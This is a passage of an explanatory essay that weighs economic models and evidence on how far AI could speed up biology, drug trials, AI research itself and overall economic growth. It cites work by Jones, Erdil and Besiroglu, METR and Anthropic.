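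The figures in the table apply only if every machine in the laboratory improves, including the centrifuges. If half of today's machine spending goes on equipment that AI can't improve, then by the same calculation the threshold rises from 53 to about 78 percent of human tasks. Progress could then be at most 36 times faster, even if AI took over every human task.

This also affects Amodei's idea of AI that directs experiments through people. A technician who follows an AI's instructions at the bench is still doing a human task, at human speed and for a human wage. Robots would remove that limit, so for biology, the part of Amodei's definition about controlling laboratory equipment matters more than the part about being smarter than Nobel laureates.

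### How strong the bottlenecks are

All of these figures depend on $\theta$, and the threshold moves a long way when it changes:

| $\theta$ | Largest gain if AI takes over no human tasks | Share of human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 7.6 times | 5% |
| −0.5 | 3.4 times | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 times | 68% |
| Minus infinity | 1.5 times | 85% |

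The best direct evidence for a $\theta$ of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated $\theta$ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and it was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they measured how the abilities of people on a team combine, not how the work of fast machines combines with slow experiments. Jones acknowledges the difference and argues that the same principles apply. They might, but a weak co-author can lower a paper's quality, not just delay it as a slow experiment would.

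Jones also appeals to history. Statistical software can do a calculation in seconds that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't obviously advanced much faster. Astronomy and biology still have many unanswered questions despite telescopes and microscopes. In his 2026 talk, he adds the example of AlphaFold, which he expects to help with the discovery of cancer drugs but not to speed it up tenfold.

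These examples are convincing evidence that research doesn't work like an ordinary average, but they can't show whether $\theta$ is −1 or −0.5. If statistical software made up 5 percent of spending, making it infinitely good would speed up economics by 11 percent in the first case and 17 percent in the second. Nobody can measure progress in economics precisely enough to tell these apart. Yet changing $\theta$ from −1 to −0.5 lowers the threshold for a tenfold gain from 53 percent of human tasks to 30 percent.

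Errors are another reason to expect strong bottlenecks. A score of 98 percent is excellent on an exam, but a rocket may explode if 2 percent of its parts fail. An AI that is right most of the time may take over fewer tasks than its test scores suggest, because people still have to check its work.

Claims about AI scientists deserve the same caution. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* reports that early users of a system called Kosmos estimated that it does six months of research in a day. If that covered everything researchers do, their fields would now be advancing more than a hundred times faster. More likely, the estimate covers reading and analysis, which are only part of researchers' work.

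### Ways around a bottleneck

Jones's model assumes a fixed list of tasks, but laboratories can reorganise their work. When intelligence is abundant, researchers can plan each experiment much more carefully and learn more from the result. The worked example leaves out this effect because it holds productivity at the remaining human tasks constant. If better planning doubled that productivity, the threshold for a tenfold gain would fall from 53 to 33 percent.

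Reorganisation can also have the opposite effect, since new tools create new jobs for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computing transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people's share of the important tasks stayed high.

Inventors can also speed up the slow step itself. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best, with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes. He also wants DNA to become another hundred times cheaper. Its price fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has been flat or rising since 2020. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes laboratory methods that evolve proteins far faster than nature does. These methods work only when researchers can define a measurable goal, which rules out many questions about disease.

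Some slow steps will be hard to remove. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Laboratories also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

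The most ambitious way around experiments is to simulate them. Biologists hope to build a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace many tests on real cells. But such a model has to learn from measurements. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a large and unusually tidy collection of protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that cancer has no equivalent. Measuring what is in a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't fully measure a tumour cell and then watch it become resistant to a drug.

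Simulation is therefore best at replacing the kinds of experiments that people have already done many times. That can still save a huge amount of time, because finding one protein's shape used to take a doctoral student years. Biology will probably speed up a great deal where good data exist and only a little where scientists have yet to collect them.

### Mathematics and drug development compared

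Jones expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the tasks consist of thinking. Recent results in mathematics fit this prediction. In six months, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved, which is 16 times the pace of the best previous year. This is an imperfect test of the model, because the model measures progress per dollar and AI companies have spent heavily on famous problems. But mathematicians don't have to wait for slow experiments, such as studies of aging in mice, and a computer can check the finished proof.

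Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a different model, in which AI helps scientists search through possible combinations but does not replace the scientists. They too find large differences between fields and between stages of research. AI has more to work with in data-rich biology than in physics, where unexplained observations are rare, and it helps more with design than with choosing questions.

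The slowest stage of drug development is clinical trials, which come after a drug has been discovered. They take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that several of the largest drugmakers say AI has cut the time to create new molecules and bring them to the clinic by as much as half. If the work before trials used to take five years, halving it would shorten the whole process from 12.5 years to 10. Eliminating it would leave 7.5 years, making the process about 1.7 times faster.

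Amodei could reply that the number of new medicines matters more than how long each one takes. If companies tested ten times as many good drugs at once, ten times as many would eventually come out, provided hospitals could find enough patients. But long trials limit how often researchers can learn from failures. If each trial took 7.5 years, a drug based on the results of an earlier trial would not finish its own trial within Amodei's ten years, whereas one-year trials would allow up to ten rounds.

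Amodei expects about a year from start to finish. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need very large studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. The COVID-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

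Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. For osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, scientists have an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7 percent of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases. If better predictions were enough, companies would be investing heavily in osteoporosis, but only two drugs are in late-stage development.

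Fractures are rare, so a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them break a bone, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. A nearly perfect drug would need fewer patients, but its effect would still be visible only after some people in the untreated group had fractures. Teslo also points out that AI needs data from human trials to get better at designing drugs, so slow trials also slow its improvement.

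Amodei's one-year trial is therefore plausible for a fast-spreading infection but much less so for diseases that take years to do harm. Regulators could shorten trials by accepting earlier signs of benefit, such as higher bone density instead of fewer fractures. Amodei acknowledges the problem for ageing, the hardest case, writing that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within five to ten years, they might not know it yet.

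### Whether discoveries get harder

A tenfold speed-up might still not deliver a century of progress in a decade. Amodei's comparison is with what human biologists would have achieved over the next 50 to 100 years, when their budgets would probably have grown. In Jones's equation, the level of $Z$ depends on the total research done up to that point. If research effort would have grown by 2 percent a year, the next 100 years would contain as much research as 320 years at today's level, and biology would have to go 32 times faster to fit that into ten years. At the lower end of Amodei's range, 50 years of growing effort would equal 86 years at today's level, which a speed-up of about nine times would fit into ten years.

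Some fields have needed more and more research effort just to keep progress steady. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Jones points out that if discoveries get harder in this way, a burst of AI research will speed up such trends most at the beginning.

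Economists disagree about how general the pattern is. In newer work described by EIG, Teresa Fort and colleagues studied more than four decades of data on American companies and found that each dollar of research produces at least as many ideas as before. But they measured ideas partly by patents, and a patent today may be worth less than one in 1980.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence itself

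Some sceptics argue that intelligence may not be able to rise far above the human level, a case the economist Noah Smith discusses on his blog, Noahpinion. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because polishing a nearly round ball hardly changes it. He accepts that clever people have not quite reached the limit and that machines have better memory and speed, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from notebooks and computers.

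Others argue that the world itself limits how much more intelligence can help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some events, such as elections, involve so much chance that trained people already predict them almost as well as anything could. Clifford Sosin observes that a better reasoner can fill gaps between known facts but needs contact with reality to produce new facts.

AI has settled many mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. This counts against Chollet's picture, at least within mathematics, because it would not have happened if people had been close to the limit there. Sosin's argument is harder to answer, and it is close to Amodei's own point about data. Neither Chollet nor Sosin shows that more intelligence is useless in a laboratory, since someone still has to choose which facts to collect.

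Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if the sceptics are right about individual intelligence. One of his reasons is that companies can easily copy AI, and another is that AI could gather a factory's unwritten skills. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody at Zeiss could write down how they do it. An AI that watched every worker and sensor might work out such methods much faster than a rival company could.

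His most speculative idea is that nature may follow "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to understand but not too complicated for a computer to use. His example is language, which models now write fluently even though linguists never found simple rules that explain it. But the models learned from an immense amount of text, and nobody has a comparable record of what happens inside living cells, so this idea is limited by the same shortage of data as the virtual cell.

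Jones's model is a stronger reply to Chollet than any of these. It measures productivity as output per dollar, so a cheap, fast AI copy raises productivity even if it is no smarter than a good scientist. If AI took over 80 percent of human tasks, machines would need to become only about 11 times as productive for progress to go ten times faster. Lower costs and higher speed could produce that gain without superhuman insight.

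A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei is too cautious. According to the post, he seems to assume that AI will stay slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, with no good argument for why it would stop there. But if AI had taken over half of human research tasks, raising machine productivity from 100 times today's level to infinity would increase the gain only from 6.8 to 9 times. Radically smarter AI would make a much bigger difference if it designed better laboratory robots, because it could then take over the tasks that were holding it back.

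## Whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own progress

*Machines of Loving Grace* starts from AI that has just passed the level of leading experts and asks what it could do over the following decade. If such systems can also do AI research, they may not stay near that level for long. Each generation would help build a better one, and weaknesses found in today's tests could be gone within months. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace.

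In 2024, Amodei expected AI that does AI research to speed up its own progress only modestly. By January 2026, he said AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so helping to build its own successors. He runs Anthropic, the source of much of the evidence, so he is well informed but not neutral.

### The feedback loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and helping build more chips. Most of the debate is about software, where progress could be fastest because it needs no new factories.

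Software efficiency is how much AI ability a company gets from a given amount of computing. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. The company can then run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns:

$$\text{AI researchers} = \frac{A K}{c}$$

Here $A$ is software efficiency, $K$ is the computing power set aside for running AI researchers, and $c$ is the computing power one AI researcher needs when $A$ is 1. More researchers find more improvements, which raise $A$ again.

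This loop always produces more research, but the remaining improvements may get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on $r$, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If $r$ is above 1, the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

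Suppose a laboratory has 100 AI researchers and 100 researcher-years of work behind it. Doubling the total takes one year. If $r$ is 1.2, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.3, so the same chips now run 230 researchers. The next doubling requires 200 researcher-years, which 230 researchers finish in 0.87 years. If $r$ is 0.6, the laboratory has only 152 researchers for the same job and needs 1.32 years. The table continues both runs, updating the number of researchers after each doubling:

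| Doubling of total research | Researchers if $r$ = 1.2 | Years taken | Researchers if $r$ = 0.6 | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Second | 230 | 0.87 | 152 | 1.32 |
| Third | 528 | 0.76 | 230 | 1.74 |
| Fourth | 1,213 | 0.66 | 348 | 2.30 |

Taken literally, the first run reaches infinite efficiency in just under eight years. That is impossible, so at some point the software would approach a limit and $r$ would fall. The run also speeds up gradually at first. With an $r$ of 2, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and efficiency would become infinite in two years.

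### Whether ideas get harder to find fast enough

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how dramatic a software explosion would be once AI could do all of the research. They put $r$ somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and guessed that full automation would at first make software progress about eight times as fast. They thought there was a roughly 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and a roughly 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

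These are guesses fed through a simulation, and the range for $r$ includes the values used in both runs in the table. The estimates of how far software could improve before reaching a limit are even less reliable, because they rest on interviews about what might be possible. Davidson has agreed with a critic that the uncertainty about those limits is much wider than the simulation allowed, which would make the most extreme outcomes more likely.

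Automation could still bring rapid progress, and risks with it, even if $r$ is below 1. Suppose progress starts at eight times today's pace and $r$ is 0.6. Efficiency would rise about 23-fold before progress slowed to today's pace. If efficiency now triples every year, that rise would fit nearly three years of progress at today's pace into about 14 months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. They multiply three numbers: the return to research ($r$), how much a better model adds to research effort, and how much better software improves the model. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or chips.

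They estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff and computing devoted to finding improvements, which gives a return of about 1. They measure the link from software to ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive ($1/6.5 \approx 0.15$). They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents arrived. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, though they think it has been rising.

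Changing one badly measured number by a factor of two is enough to reverse this result. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, because it includes improvements from every stage of training. If research inputs still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to around 7 percent, so the loop would already be self-sustaining.

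Until AI can do all of the research, the speed of progress also depends on how its software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software that gets more AI research out of each chip from software that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. Its model treats tasks as weak links, as Jones's model does for other sciences, so a million extra copies of an AI help very little if they are all waiting for the same human decision.

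Progress can also come in spurts. AI may be very good at speeding up one part of training and useless at another. If each part uses half of the computing, making the first part infinitely efficient only halves the total. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can get at most twice as fast. So a year of rapid gains is weak evidence about the next year.

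### Whether experiments run out of computing power

An AI system that does research still has to test its promising ideas by training models, which takes scarce chips. If progress is limited by how many experiments can be run, adding many more AI researchers would mostly increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

The speed-up would depend partly on how easily research labour can substitute for computing, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but below 1, research needs both. Suppose labour and computing have equal weight and a laboratory gets a thousand times as much labour but no more chips. Its effective research effort rises about 330-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, 32-fold if it is 1, twofold if it is 0.5, and not at all if it is 0.

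Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If the companies responded by shifting heavily towards computing, they must have found it fairly interchangeable with labour. The first version of the analysis shows this pattern, with an elasticity of 2.58.

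The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. Models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing got cheaper. Companies still kept spending more on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

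So the same data support both an explosion and a complete block. Whitfill and Wu think an explosion is plausible in the first case. In the second, an explosion would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could have started it without AI, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data provide only limited evidence because there are just 27 observations. Lacking better figures, the study also assumes that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant over the ten years, but if it changed a lot, the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong.

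People who expect an intelligence explosion usually reply that better researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. That helps if AI keeps getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, but a single improvement would only postpone the problem. The argument that efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs is less convincing, because companies will use the same savings to train bigger models, and later experiments will have to match that scale.

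The number of chips a company has isn't fixed in the long run, either, because a company with better AI earns or raises more money and can buy more of them. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It evidently considers AI labour a good use of scarce chips, but outsiders can't tell how much experimental work this displaced without knowing the starting share.

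### What the companies have measured

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May, compared with a low single-digit share before February 2025. This shows that engineers now leave most of the code-writing to Claude, but it is very little evidence of how fast research is moving, since the share could be the same at any pace.

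Output is a little more informative. The typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI tends to write longer code, and people ask for code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Even if each line were as useful as before, output would rise less than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. If coding and everything else contribute equally to a researcher's output, eight times the code and no change in the rest gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 times the output. If progress in turn depends equally on researchers and computing, and computing stays the same, progress is about 1.7 times as fast.

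In a March survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's own experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Today's tools are far better, but there is no reason to think that people now judge their own speedup more accurately.

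Tests with a fixed goal avoid this problem. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. AI is plainly superhuman at this kind of task, but somebody has already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

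Anthropic also tried to test judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic chose moments when the human was about to make a mistake, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. The 64 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than its users, and the improvement over the earlier model is more interesting than the score itself.

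The closest example of AI carrying out a whole research project is Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that study how to make AI behave as its developers intend. In April, the agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

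The project is good evidence that AI can invent and test methods when it can check its success against a numerical score. It doesn't measure how fast any developer's best models are improving, and a method that works only on small models would not help AI speed up its own progress.

### Whether development has sped up

Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic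 risk from the models of mid-July was low, and adds that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR wrote the review as part of a larger assessment, for which its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this:

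| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration that METR attributes to AI | Perhaps 80% |

This is much better evidence than lines of code because it measures the resulting models. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. But the 80 percent figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If that figure is right, AI has added about 80 percent to the old pace and everything else has added about 20 percent.

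Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it was open to several interpretations. The benchmarks behind the index are also getting too easy, and the starting period may have been unusually slow.

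A doubled pace of research doesn't show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. At a strength of 0.6, which is too weak for that, better AI still speeds up research, and fast-growing supplies of staff and chips can keep progress accelerating for years. Evidence of a strong enough loop would have to show that progress keeps speeding up after subtracting the effect of those supplies. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

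### Whether better AI researchers would be better at everything else

Even an explosion in AI research might not produce powerful AI in Amodei's sense, which must surpass experts in most fields. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let it practise most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improved itself in an isolated datacenter would keep improving on tests while its ability in the outside world lagged behind.

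Unlike programmers, whose code is the work itself, most workers leave behind only descriptions of what they did. Reed compares learning from such descriptions to learning chess from commentary instead of from games, and says there is "no Github for closing a Series B", a round of investment in a young company. An AI's ability to learn more from each example wouldn't help with work for which there are no examples.

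Simulation is the obvious way around this, and it works well for chess because the rules are known. Reed doubts that it would work for running a company or an election campaign, because the AI couldn't check whether the simulation was right. Some of the information, such as what customers will pay for a new product, also doesn't exist until someone offers them the product. He notes that even for code, human maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular benchmark.

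A stronger reply is that an AI could learn on the job, as people do. Most new employees become useful within months, even though they have never practised that exact job. Reed answers that researchers couldn't develop a good method of learning without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. This seems too pessimistic. Companies can already test it on code, mathematics, games and work in their own offices, and they sell their models across much of the economy, so the assumption of an isolated datacenter is partly unrealistic.

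Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility in their model by separating the narrow abilities that improve AI from the broad ones that matter to the economy, so that the first can accelerate without the second. The evidence so far fits this fairly well, since AI has made its most impressive gains in mathematics and programming, where it can be trained entirely on computers.

Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence but thinks it will require wide deployment first. How long that takes would vary greatly by job. A thousand copies selling software by phone could together collect 80,000 hours of practice, about as much as a human career, in less than four days. Copies that choose which drugs to develop would have to wait years to find out whether they had chosen well.

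## Models of the whole economy: explosive growth or slow acceleration

A tenfold speed-up in biology or AI research would not make the whole economy grow ten times faster, because people would still have to build factories, staff care homes and wire houses. In the main economic models, growth becomes explosive only once machines can do all or nearly all of the tasks people do. The disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to automate the last of these tasks, and estimates run from a few years to more than a century. Powerful AI as Amodei defines it has no body, so much of the timing depends on robots.

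Explosive growth means growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more. Income per person doubles every 35 years at 2 percent, the long-run rate in the United States, and would double in less than three years at 30 percent.

### Workers that a company can build

Today a company can buy more machines whenever it has the money, but it can't speed up the growth of the population it hires from. Eventually there are too few people to operate the extra machines, so each one adds less output than the one before. A machine that could do everything a worker does would remove this limit. Output would pay for more machine workers, which would produce more output to pay for still more.

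Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put this argument into two equations. If capital does all the work, output is

$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

Here $K$ is the stock of capital, including digital workers and robots, $A$ is productivity, and $\beta$ describes how strongly output responds to more capital. Research raises productivity at the rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I_A^{\lambda}$$

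where $I_A$ is spending on research, $\phi$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. Growth keeps accelerating if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put $\lambda/\phi$ at about 0.32 for the US economy. At that value, permanently doubling research spending raises productivity by about 25 percent in the long run. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling capital doubles output, so doubling both research spending and capital multiplies output by about 2.5. Because output more than doubles, the next round of investment is proportionally larger. The condition holds for any $\beta$ above 0.68, so the argument still works with fairly strong diminishing returns to capital.

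Taken literally, the equations lead to infinite output on a particular date, as the software feedback loop does when $r$ is above 1. In practice, growth would speed up until it was limited by something whose supply can't be increased quickly, such as land or energy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such limits exist, but they complain that people who raise them rarely calculate how much growth could happen before the limits took effect.

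A similar loop may explain why growth accelerated over most of history. More output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop ended around 1900, when people in richer countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose. This history gives the model some support, although data on early economies are poor and some economists credit institutions instead of population.

### What a digital worker would have to cost

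Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if digital workers were cheap enough. From the size of the US labour force and capital stock, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year when the cost of a digital worker, in dollars, is at most

$$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where $s$ is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate the cost at $15,000, on the assumption that a digital worker needs as much computing as a human brain, about $10^{15}$ operations per second. The economy would then have to save 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have often done.

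The result is sensitive to the cost. Their estimate assumes that an H100 chip runs about twice as fast as Epoch AI's current figure for it, and it leaves out robots, although they mention that a spot-welding robot costs around $100,000. The table puts these changes into their formula:

| Assumption | Cost per worker | Saving rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $15,000 | 20% |
| Chips half as fast | $30,000 | 32% |
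| Central estimate plus a quarter of a robot | $40,000 | 40% |
| Central estimate plus a whole robot | $115,000 | 83% |
| Brain needs ten times as much computing | $150,000 | 100% |

A robot working around the clock would cover about four people's shifts, so a quarter of a robot per worker is reasonable for physical jobs. Some East Asian countries have saved 40 percent of their output, but no economy could save 83 percent. Prices would fall, though. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the cost of computing halves every 2.5 years. At that rate, even the last row would return to the central estimate in about eight years. Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them.

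A more basic objection is that more workers make an economy bigger without making anyone richer. If a country doubled its population and its farms, each person would eat the same amount as before. But digital workers don't eat, so their output would go to people. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people could consume far more of what already exists, since raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would take many times the current output. They still expect explosive growth to be harder to reach if AI can't speed up research.

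They put the odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. They think governments could delay it but would probably not prevent it, because the gains from allowing it would be so large. Their example is England, which from the 1780s tried to keep its skilled workers and new machinery from going abroad. Smugglers got both out, and England had given up by the 1840s.

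Epoch AI turned this kind of reasoning into a simulator, *GATE* (2025). Its first part converts investment into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements. The second part converts this into the share of human tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers to do them. The last part calculates economic output and reinvests some of it in AI. Users can change the assumptions, including how much compute full automation requires and how easily AI can replace people. The simulator also accounts for energy limits, scarce land and the cost of expanding production quickly.

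*GATE* is useful for working out what a set of assumptions implies, but it can't show when machines will be able to do physical work. It treats tasks as a single list that AI automates as compute grows, without separating manual tasks from mental ones. Anyone who enters an amount of compute for full automation is therefore assuming that robots will be ready when that much compute is available.

### Why the remaining tasks slow everything down

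Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have built the best-known model of slow acceleration. (Charles Jones is not the Benjamin Jones who built the model of research described earlier.) Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as a combination of many tasks:

$$Y = \left[\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

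This version leaves out the weights on tasks. $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ done by machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, at 0.3, so every task is essential.

The exponent in the formula is the $\theta$ in Benjamin Jones's model:

$$\theta = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

An elasticity of 0.3 corresponds to a $\theta$ of about −2.33. That implies a much stronger bottleneck than Benjamin Jones's preferred value of −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

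Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values include the effect of businesses handing new tasks to machines, so the elasticity between fixed tasks should be lower. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar set of studies, with a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but apply it to tasks without this correction, so Jones and Tonetti's approach is more reliable.

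They also point to computers. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought enough of it to raise its share.

Automation is still the main source of growth in their model. They estimate that machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did.

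These historical estimates depend on how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. They report a rate of about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, their minimum for the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the weak link in their results.

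Broader history also favours slow acceleration. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk on 1 May, Jones (2026) suggests that such inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next one. But they are weak evidence about powerful AI, because none of them could do most of the work of a scientist or an office worker.

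### What unlimited software would be worth

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. Suppose AI made it free and unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is a harmonic average of the tasks, weighted by their share of spending. If each task starts at 1 and software becomes infinite, output becomes

$$\frac{1}{\frac{0.98}{1} + \frac{0.02}{\infty}} = \frac{1}{0.98} \approx 1.02$$

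The economy is only about 2 percent richer, because the other 98 percent of work hasn't changed. For a task with a share $s$ of spending and any elasticity below one, output is multiplied by

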